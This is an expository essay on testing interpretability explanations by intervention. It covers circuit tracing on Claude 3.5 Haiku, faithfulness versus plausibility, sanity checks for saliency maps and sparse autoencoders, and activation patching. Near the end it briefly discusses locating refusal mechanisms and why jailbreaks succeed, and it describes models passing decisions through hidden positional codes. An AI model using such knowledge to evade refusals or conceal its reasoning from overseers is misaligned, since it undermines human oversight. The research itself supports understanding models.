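# Causal faithfulness: testing explanations of AI models by intervention

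## What a faithful explanation is, and how an intervention tests it

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs come out right, and nobody can simply read the reason for an answer off those numbers. Interpretability researchers therefore produce explanations, such as a highlighted sentence, a wiring diagram, a label on a neuron, or a paragraph of English. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produces the model's behaviour. One way to test this is to change something in the model or its input, use the explanation to predict what should happen, and compare the prediction with what does happen.

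Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or it could have seen enough similar sentences in training to go directly from Dallas to Austin.

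The researchers had a tool that breaks the model's internal state into features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. One group of features responded to Texas. The researchers drew a diagram of which features drove which, with an arrow from Dallas to Texas and further arrows from Texas and from a "capital" group towards Austin. The diagram was still a hypothesis. To test it, they repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a California group where the Texas group had been. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features, switched on the California ones and let the rest of the model run. The model answered "Sacramento".

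Simpler interventions also had the effects the diagram implied. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, barely affected the features that promote saying a capital, and made the model name other states' capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model produce continuations that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before they measured any of these effects, because it is easy to assemble a group afterwards that fits the result.

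So the model has an internal representation that works as "the state in question is Texas", and its answer depends on that representation. The experiment doesn't rule out other routes to the answer, and the researchers also found shortcut reasoning running alongside the two steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a later joint report from five organisations, describe the same mixture in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model. They also caution that a diagram of this kind traces one run on one prompt. It can show how the model reached Austin here, but not directly how models store facts in general.

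The features, however, come from a substitute network, not from Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The researchers trained this network, which has 30 million features, to imitate some of the model's layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, reports that the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers can add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly on any single prompt, but they point out that two networks with matching outputs may still use different mechanisms.

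The Dallas result still counts as evidence because the researchers made the swap in the real model, which then output "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this point but add that the check is only partly independent of the substitute, since the features that the experimenters change still belong to the substitute. They treat the experiment as the best available standard despite this limit, which seems about right. Some of the internal evidence is also weaker than it looks. The swapping procedure holds certain activations at fixed values, which guarantees part of the agreement between diagram and model, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on the model's actual output. They also say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

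### The parts of a network

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. Any vector the network computes along the way is called an *activation*. Two kinds of component revise the vectors. *Attention heads* move information between token positions, so information about "Dallas" can reach the end of the prompt. Blocks of neurons, called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, work on one position at a time.

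At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose Austin has a logit of 9 and Sacramento a logit of 4. The logit difference is 5, which makes Austin about 148 times as probable as Sacramento (*e* to the power 5). If an intervention lowers Austin's logit to 3 and raises Sacramento's to 7, the difference becomes −4. The change of sign shows that the preference flipped, and the drop of 9 shows how far it moved.

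Single neurons make poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers generally suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept across many neurons. They therefore look for *directions* in activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, and simple arithmetic gives the amount of that pattern in any activation. For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction from the activation deletes that direction. This leaves (1.44, −1.08), for which the same calculation gives zero. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have far more entries.

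A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds directions without anyone specifying them. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large set, and each direction in the set is called an *SAE feature*. The substitute network in the Dallas experiment, a cross-layer transcoder, is similar, but it learns to predict the output of the MLP blocks, so it can replace part of the computation. Šekrst and Geld stress that an SAE's training rewards accurate rebuilding from few directions and does not reward readability. A person or another model names each feature afterward by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common, so a name like "Texas" is a guess.

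### Five kinds of claim

Naming a feature is only one way to make a claim about a network. Tests exist for five kinds of claim, and the right test depends on the kind:

1. Which parts of the input mattered. A classifier rates a film review as positive, and a heat map marks "awesome" as the word that counted most. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat maps as claims of exactly this sort, which anyone can test by erasing the marked words.
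2. Which components form a *circuit*, meaning a subset of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. GPT-2, an older language model, can continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, and a circuit claim lists the components responsible.
3. Which variable an activation carries. In the Dallas case the variable is "the state in question", with the value Texas for one prompt and California for the other.
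4. What a neuron or feature stands for. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor, "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well, and only one of the two labels implies that the model is biased.
5. An account in words. A natural language autoencoder, for instance, turns an activation into a few fragments of English. In one case that Šekrst and Geld discuss, the text for a model halfway through a rhyming couplet described an intention to end the next line on "rabbit".

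Lee and colleagues ask that any such claim be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. The Texas claim meets this requirement, because it would have been evidence against the two-step account if the model had kept answering "Austin" after the swap. A claim that some region of the network "has to do with geography" is much harder to disprove, because almost any result is compatible with it.

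### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that people often confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to humans. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) shows that an explanation can have one without the other. A copy of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but explains nothing to a human reader. If you instead asked people which words would have swayed them and presented their answers as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

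An odd-looking explanation is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a heat map indicates that a sentiment classifier relies on "the" and "a". The map may be wrong, or the classifier may have picked up an accidental pattern in its training data, in which case the map is right and the classifier is flawed. We can't tell which by inspecting the map, so Jacovi and Goldberg want to exclude human judgements of quality from evaluations of faithfulness.

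"True reasoning process" still needs pinning down. Lyu and colleagues found no agreed formal definition. Researchers tend to define faithfulness through whatever test they happen to use, and the results often conflict. Work on the internals of networks mostly takes a causal reading, which Lee and colleagues summarise: a method counts as faithful if it picks out features causally linked to the behaviour, with interventions as the check. (The "Causal Faithfulness Condition" of causal graph theory, which Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, examine, is a different idea: it is the assumption that a population contains no statistical independences beyond those its causal graph entails.)

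Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. At the time, researchers commonly took an explanation method, constructed a case where it failed, and declared the method unfaithful. They thought this was unproductive because such a case could always be found. An explanation is an approximation, so it leaves information out. There are fewer possible short explanations than possible computations, so some computations must share an explanation that fits at least one of them badly. A copy of all the weights avoids this problem only because it leaves nothing out, which also makes it useless as an explanation.

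If every usable explanation fails somewhere, a yes-or-no verdict carries almost no information. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of input, down to single inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They left the measures as a challenge to the field. A grade suits the Dallas explanation because "the model goes through Texas" describes one real route to Austin but omits the shortcut. The grade would measure how much of the answer the Texas route accounts for.

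### Interventions and the model as answer key

Looking inside a network without changing anything usually doesn't show which information the network uses. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model may not use everything it knows. A translation model, for example, might encode a sentence's grammatical structure without using it to translate. They cite experiments in which language models encoded tense and number even though neither was relevant to the task. Finding Texas in an activation therefore doesn't show whether the answer depends on it.

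An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the input or to an internal value, made while the rest of the network runs as usual. The idea comes from the theory of causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill. Three equations describe the grill:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

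With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat is also 3, which is well done. If we then set the flame to 1 by some outside means, we replace the second equation with "flame = 1" and leave the other two alone. The meat drops to 1, which is rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only from causes to effects. A low flame is normally evidence that the knob is low, but not when we have set the flame ourselves.

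The Texas swap works the same way. The prompt still contains "Dallas", everything computed before the swap is unchanged, and the later layers compute their answer from the altered state.

We can grade an explanation by comparing its predictions with the real model's output under intervention. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output on input *x*, and let *f*(*x*; *A* ← *a*) be its output when an experimenter forces component *A* to take the value *a*. The explanation predicts the second output, and we check the prediction by running the model with that intervention. We can call the real model, run under a specified intervention, an *intervention oracle*, though this is not a standard term. For the Dallas prompt with California forced in place of Texas, the explanation predicted Sacramento and the oracle returned Sacramento. Repeating the comparison over many prompts and swaps gives a score. An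 explanation that predicts 45 of 50 swaps correctly scores 90% on those prompts and swaps, which is the kind of bounded grade that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for.

(*Activation oracles* are something else: Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations, and those answers are explanations that themselves need grading.)

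Most sciences have no such answer key. A doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at once, so a clinical trial assigns treatments at random and compares groups. Often researchers can't do even that and must infer causes from passive observation, and Zhang and Spirtes write for them. A network is much easier to experiment on. In a deterministic system without loops, like the grill, the inputs fix every other value, and a network's computation of its logits is such a system, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An experimenter with access to the weights can record every intermediate value, run the same input again with exactly one of them changed, and attribute the whole difference in output to that change. The experimenter can repeat this thousands of times without earlier runs affecting later ones.

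Researchers can know exactly which numbers an intervention changed without knowing what those numbers meant or whether the model would ever reach the altered state by itself. Lindsey and colleagues met a mild form of the last problem when they swapped in places other than U.S. states. The answer still changed, but some of these swaps required a stronger intervention. The researchers suspect that the swapped-in features fit less naturally with the mechanisms the prompt had activated.

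Readers can now repeat a version of the experiment without a laboratory. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting models, explains the Dallas prompt and provides controls for suppressing each step. If a reader suppresses the "capital" step, the model answers "Texas".

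## Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

The Dallas diagram looked right before anyone tested it, because most people would also think of Texas first and then Austin. The diagram would have looked just as convincing, but been wrong, if the model had gone directly from Dallas to Austin.

### The argument against human judges

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because a rater would have to know the model's actual reasoning to compare the explanation with it, and anyone who knew that reasoning would not need the explanation. Raters who don't know it can only judge plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what they would expect a sensible model to do.

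Scoring explanations against human labels has a similar problem. Annotators mark the words that justify the right answer, and an explanation scores well if it picks out the same words. But the labels record what a model *should* rely on, and it may rely on something else. Suppose a classifier has learned that film reviews mentioning Spielberg are usually positive, and it rates "Spielberg's latest is wonderful" as positive because of the name. Annotators would mark "wonderful", so an explanation that marks "wonderful" would get full credit despite being false, and the true explanation, which marks "Spielberg", would get none. Labels are even less useful when the model is wrong, which is when developers most want an explanation, because annotators have nothing sensible to mark.

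Other researchers measure whether explanations help people do a job, such as deciding when to trust a model's answers to trivia questions. Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical heat map to show why this doesn't measure faithfulness either. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People could use the map to decide which answers to trust, even though it doesn't show how the model reached them.

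Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who always accepts its answer is also right 80 times. When shown a heat map with each answer, the user reverses the answer whenever only commas and full stops are highlighted, because those maps look silly, and is now right 100 times. But the highlights were random, so every map gives a false account of what the model used.

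Plausible explanations can help users even when plausibility is imperfectly correlated with correctness. Suppose the explanations highlight content words for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The user accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and reverses 8 right answers and 14 wrong ones, which makes 72 + 14 = 86 correct decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg write that any degree of correlation between plausibility and model performance will improve user performance, which is a little too strong. If the explanations highlighted content words for 70% of the wrong answers, the same user would make 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 from accepting every answer. But when user performance does improve, the explanations don't have to be faithful.

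An intervention would quickly expose the invented map. A tester would delete the highlighted words, separately delete the same number of other words of the same kind, and compare how often each deletion changes the model's answer. If the highlights were random, the two rates would be about equal.

One might object that checking is often easier than discovering. Plenty of people can follow a proof that they could never have found, so perhaps a person can recognise a faithful explanation without having understood the model beforehand. But a reader checks a proof by testing each step against rules that the reader knows. The nearest equivalent for a network is to change a component and see what happens, and reading the explanation again is no substitute. So the objection shows that people can take part in testing, which Jacovi and Goldberg needn't deny, and it doesn't rescue ratings. (The argument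 also has less force for a network that somebody built to a known design, because there a judge really does have the answer.)

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They also cite a study in which even experts trusted explanations too readily.

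### Saliency maps, a BERT neuron and attention

The argument matters in practice because, since about 2018, researchers have repeatedly found convincing explanations that were not faithful.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps that highlight pixels to explain an image classifier's decisions. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. This destroys the classifier's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains how it recognises a bird should degrade too. Maps from some methods did, but those from others, notably guided backpropagation, barely changed. They still traced the object's outline, which an edge detector can do without a classifier. People had found these maps persuasive because they highlighted the outline a person would look for when recognising a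 bird.

The test is easy to run, and it catches explanations that don't depend on the weights and so can't describe what the network learned. A map that passes depends on the weights in some way, but it may still mark the wrong pixels.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a different fault in the labelling of single neurons. Researchers usually labelled a neuron in BERT, an older language model, by collecting the sentences that activated it most and looking for a common theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with several datasets and found that the same neuron could have clear but unrelated themes in different datasets, each convincing by itself. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of English.

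Suppose a neuron responds to any past event described with a number. The ten sentences that activate it most would all be match results in a collection of sports reports, and dated battles in a history book. A researcher with only the sports reports would label it a "match result" neuron, and more sports reports would only make the researcher more confident in that label.

The dispute over attention was less conclusive. An attention head computes weights that determine how much information it takes from each position, and many researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text classifiers with an attention layer. For each input, they searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found some. If two very different sets of weights give nearly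 the same prediction, it's hard to see why either one should be the explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that training fits the attention weights and the rest of the network together, so weights substituted for a single input may not belong to any model that training could produce. They tried the harder task of training a second model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention, and succeeded to some extent. But they also found that a simpler model did better when given the original weights as a guide, which showed that those weights carried useful information.

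Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to unstated assumptions about what faithfulness is. Jain and Wallace's test assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so similar cases should get similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg endorse neither assumption, and the second is hard to believe because networks with matching outputs can have different mechanisms. If two such networks reason differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too. The dispute therefore left open how faithful attention is, but it ended the practice of assuming the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude more generally that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other.

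### Readable features in random networks

SAE features look like an improvement on neurons, and many have labels that people find clear. A single SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers now usually have a language model write the labels. They then score each label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Researchers have often taken high scores as a sign that the SAE found something the network had learned.

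In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted for SAEs the test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of those models. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and another was the model before any training. They also built a control that kept the trained weights but fed in a new random vector each time a token occurred, so each occurrence of "dog" had a different vector.

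Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE. The same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

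On the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised network had learned nothing, yet its features were about as easy to describe as those of the trained one.

A given token enters a random network as the same vector every time, and the random weights scramble it consistently. A feature can therefore respond only to "dog", and "the word *dog*" is then an accurate description of it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if later features stand for more abstract things, but stayed low in randomised models. This measure could therefore distinguish trained from randomised models even where the readability score couldn't.

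The descriptions of the random features may well be true of those features without being evidence of what the network learned. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They also report exceptions to the overlap between trained and random models. The gap was wider in their smallest models, and earlier work had found clear gaps in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games.

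Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. On Gemma-2-2B, they trained some SAEs normally and others with every direction kept close to its random starting point, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, which suggests that high scores don't require learned directions.

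Restricted SAEs did about as well as normal ones on an *intervention* test, which is more troubling. The test starts from a fact such as "Paris is in France" and copies in selected feature values from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the one attribute and how well it leaves the others alone. Restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and normal ones 0.72.

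This result needs some care. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves real room for learning, and the encoder was free to learn as usual. The experimenters also trained a mask to choose which feature values to copy, so some of the success may belong to the mask. When they froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and when they froze the encoder instead it was 0.63. The test does detect something, in other words, but a score of 0.72 means little to a reader who doesn't know that nearly random directions can match it. (The same trouble affects flexible maps from activations to hypothesised variables, which can fit random networks too.)

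Korznikov and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true directions. They mixed 3,200 chosen directions into artificial activations, with a few active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

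### Attention heads that match known biology

Agreement with established science can also make an explanation plausible, and people would naturally give it more weight than a nice outline. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested an explanation of this kind for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Biologists had hoped to use the model's attention weights to tell which genes regulate which others.

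Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched TRRUST, a curated database of known regulatory pairs. The top five heads reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, against an average of 0.58. A biologist would naturally call them the regulatory heads.

He then ablated heads and measured the effect on a practical prediction. Laboratories can silence one gene in a cell and record which other genes change their activity. Kendiukhov used the model's attention between the silenced gene and each other gene to predict which would change, over 280 such experiments. The intact model had an AUROC of 0.704. Ablation lowered it by these amounts, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if ablation had no effect:

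| Heads ablated | Drop in AUROC | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 by match with TRRUST | −0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| 10 random heads | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 | below 0.00000001 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 | 0.35 |

Removing the 20 heads that best matched known biology had no detectable effect, while removing 20 random heads did some harm. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads make no causal contribution to this prediction and matter less than random ones.

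It is doubtful that the regulatory heads matter less than random heads. Ablating 50 random heads had no detectable effect, so the harm from ablating 20 probably depends on which 20 were chosen. With 50 heads ablated, the regulatory group had the larger drop, though neither drop is distinguishable from zero.

"No contribution" also refers only to the AUROC, which measures how useful the attention weights are as a predictor, and not to the model's outputs. Ablating regulatory heads shifted the logits 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads. Some of the null results may also simply reflect where the score was measured. The score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov kept reading the score from that layer, ablating later layers could not have changed it, and ablating all of layer 14 did give exactly the baseline. The match with TRRUST was strongest in late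 layers, so the same problem could affect some of the top-ranked heads.

Kendiukhov notes that the study has no positive control, meaning a case where the causal structure is known and the method is shown to find it. Given these limits, the study supports only a modest conclusion, that a good match with the database did not identify heads that this prediction depended on. Biological plausibility could not have revealed that without the ablation. A simpler comparison in the same study is more damaging to the original hope. How much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell, which can be calculated without a model, predicted the changes with an AUROC of 0.881.

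### Evidence that plausibility and faithfulness go together

These cases show that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers went looking for failures. If nine out of ten convincing explanations were faithful, the fact that an explanation was convincing would be decent evidence that it was faithful.

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) measured how faithful a model's explanations of its own answers are, using a method called activation patching. They change a few words of a question so that the right answer changes. Then, at each token position and layer, they copy the activation (the model's internal values) from the run on the original question into the run on the altered one, and record how far this restores the original answer. This produces a grid of numbers showing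 where in the network the answer came from, and they make a second grid for the text of the explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two grids. A high score means that the answer and the explanation depend on the same places in the network.

Yeo and colleagues measured plausibility by asking GPT-4o six questions about each explanation, covering qualities such as clarity and completeness, with human-written explanations as a reference. They tested six versions of Gemma 2 on two tasks, with 100 examples per task. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another and recognising statements that defy common sense. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated on both tasks, more strongly on the common-sense task. They urge caution because the sample is small.

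The six models differ a great deal in ability, and that could produce the correlation by itself. Across the six models, the correlation between faithfulness scores and accuracy, calculated from the table of results, is about 0.98 for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another and 0.85 for common sense. Better models get more answers right, write better prose and score higher on faithfulness, so there is some reason to expect more faithful explanations from them. But a user usually has one model and wants to know whether the more convincing of two explanations is the more faithful, which a comparison between models can't settle.

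Both measurements also have weaknesses. For one of the six questions, GPT-4o had to judge whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making, but it had no access to the inside of Gemma, so it was in the same position as Jacovi and Goldberg's human raters. The patching score compares where two outputs come from and doesn't measure whether what the explanation says is true. In an example from the 2024 preprint by Yeo and colleagues, two girls decorate a tree in a room with blue curtains. Asked whether the curtains are red, the smallest chat model correctly answered no, but explained that the sentence gives no information about the curtains' colour. That is false, and patching showed that the answer depended on the word "blue", yet the explanation scored 0.74. On another question, the same model supported a wrong answer with a fluent sentence about how parents provide love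 and care, and that explanation scored −0.06.

### What people need, and what works

Someone can accept that plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness and still think that faithfulness is the wrong thing to demand, or not enough. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that it is not enough. The paper considers models in which a selector picks out some words of the text and a predictor sees only those words and gives the answer. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation by construction, since the predictor saw nothing else.

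But the selector could make the decision itself and pass it on in code, for example by choosing words near the beginning for a positive review and near the end for a negative one. The predictor could then read the answer from the positions and ignore the words. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier using only the positions of the selected words. For one design, it recovered the model's decision on film reviews 69.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For a design that trains the two parts separately, the figure was 54.2%. They note that this doesn't prove the predictors used the code, only that nothing prevented it.

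A person who sees "wonderful" highlighted will assume that the model relied on the word's meaning. If the model relied on the word's position instead, the highlight is faithful by the accepted definition but misleads readers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask that an explanation give the true causes *and* that people understand it to mean what it actually means. They want explanations to help users dispute decisions, developers find bugs, and people seeking advice judge how far to trust the answer. Evaluating explanations should therefore include studying what readers take them to mean. Human judgement can't establish the causes, though, so checking whether readers are right requires experiments on the model.

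Others would rather judge a method by whether it works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They would instead choose concrete problems, measure progress on tasks with a clear result, and try simple methods first. They had some reason to change, because the team had reported earlier in 2025 that SAE features did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, despite many people's considerable work on making those features readable.

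An advantage of this standard is that it's hard to fool oneself about whether one detector catches more harmful requests than another. A detector that catches more is useful even if nobody has settled what its features mean. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that usefulness is worth measuring, but their invented heat map would pass such a test, raising the user from 80 correct decisions to 100, even though it provides no true information about the model. If the link between how the heat map looks and whether the model is correct changed, a user who had believed the highlights would have no warning. A developer who tried to repair the model by following them would be changing things at random.

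How much causal accuracy matters depends on the task. A signal that only correlates with errors is enough to sort good answers from bad ones, at least while conditions stay the same. But if the task is to stop the model from associating Dallas with Texas by changing one component, without disturbing its other knowledge, an explanation that points to the wrong component will usually fail. Success is therefore evidence that the explanation has identified a cause, as well as evidence that it is useful. The evidence is stronger if changing a randomly chosen component fails at the same task.

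## Stating the claim and choosing the intervention

Interpretability papers often summarise a finding with a claim like "this head detects the repeated name". Such a claim is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which prompts it covers, what should happen when someone changes the head, or how big the effect should be. Before running an experiment, a tester has to turn the claim into a prediction that could fail.

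The example is a much-studied task, completing prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses on these prompts. The model answers "John". It could do this by detecting that "Mary" appears twice and ruling out that name. A natural score is the logit difference, here the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary".

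### One claim, three predictions

A usable prediction names the component, the inputs, the change, the output measure and the size of the effect. Here are three versions of the claim about the head, from weakest to strongest, with invented thresholds:

1. On 500 new prompts of this form, a simple classifier that sees only the head's output identifies the repeated name at least 90% of the time.
2. If we replace the head's output with its output on the same prompt with a third name in the last slot ("Alice gave the apple to"), the average logit difference over the 500 prompts falls by at least 1. The same replacement in a randomly chosen head of that layer lowers it by less than 0.2.
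3. If we replace the head's output with its output on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the apple to", the model switches from "John" to "Mary" on at least 400 of the 500 prompts.

The classifier could succeed even if the rest of the model ignored the head. A fall in the logit difference would show that the head matters, but not what it contributes. A switch to "Mary" is less likely to happen by accident, because the claim has to be right about both what the head outputs and how later layers use it.

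The choice of prompts matters as much as the thresholds. The swap that should produce "Mary" changes the repeated name to John but keeps the repeated name in first position. A tester should also try "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which keeps Mary as the repeated name but puts her second. If the head carries the name, changing the name should flip the answer and changing the position shouldn't. If the head carries the position, the reverse should happen, and the label "detects the repeated name" needs rewording. The head may also simply pass on whichever name came last. The last name is the repeated one in all these prompts, so the tester needs some prompts where it isn't.

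Lee and colleagues give a reason to also predict what should stay the same. They complain that intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours at once, that the same intervention works on one input but not on a similar one, and that several features can appear to control the same behaviour. For our head, the tester might predict that the model still answers with a name after the swap, and that its completions of unrelated sentences hardly change.

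In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend computing several output measures and trusting the logit difference most. Components mostly add to logits, so a contribution of 2 to John's logit changes the logit difference by 2 whatever its starting value. The same contribution raises John's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. Accuracy is worse, because it changes only when a component tips the answer. The logit difference can mislead when a model strongly favours the wrong answer, because almost any damage pushes the model towards indifference, which raises the logit difference and looks like an improvement. Checking each answer's logit separately helps to expose this.

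*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the general form of a faithfulness claim: the average of a score *Y*(*X*, *I*) over a stated population of inputs *X* and a stated population of interventions *I*. Suppose an explanation has ten variables and the test swaps each one, independently, with probability 0.1. Most tests then change one variable or none. At probability 0.5, the tests are much harsher because they change about five variables at once. The explanation might match the model in 95% of the mild tests and 70% of the harsh ones. Both figures would be correct, but neither is very informative unless the swapping rule is reported with it.

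### Matching the claim to the evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* is about which things tend to occur together, *intervention* is about what happens when someone changes something, and a *counterfactual* is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself settle questions at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply these levels to claims about language models in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026).

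One of their examples is refusal. If a classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, we may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, we may say that it does so for the prompts and changes we tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak. An example of a counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked.

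A claim based on association can easily fail when tested by intervention. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments on BERT in which classifiers could identify parts of speech from the activations very accurately. When researchers deleted the information those classifiers used, BERT's ability to predict words barely declined.

The classifier prediction about our head is associational, and the prediction about the logit difference is interventional. The predicted switch to "Mary" is also interventional, but we would like to read it as the counterfactual claim that if the head had registered John as the repeated name on this same prompt, the model would have output "Mary".

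Joshi and colleagues think ordinary activation patching doesn't support that reading. In Pearl's recipe, one infers the hidden circumstances of the actual case, makes the change, and works out the consequences with those circumstances held fixed. They argue that patching only makes the change. The missing first step is a serious problem for a medical patient, since nobody knows everything that made the patient recover. But the objection seems too strict for raw activations. As Asiaee notes, a network has no randomness once the input and intervention are given. The prompt is the only circumstance, and the experimenter has it, so they can answer the counterfactual question about a vector by rerunning the model on that prompt with only that vector changed.

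The warning does apply to the words "registered John as the repeated name". We can't directly put a head in that state, so we copy a vector from another prompt and assume it carries this fact and nothing else that matters. The warning also applies to the word "the" in "the mechanism", because showing that one circuit can produce a behaviour doesn't show that no other circuit can.

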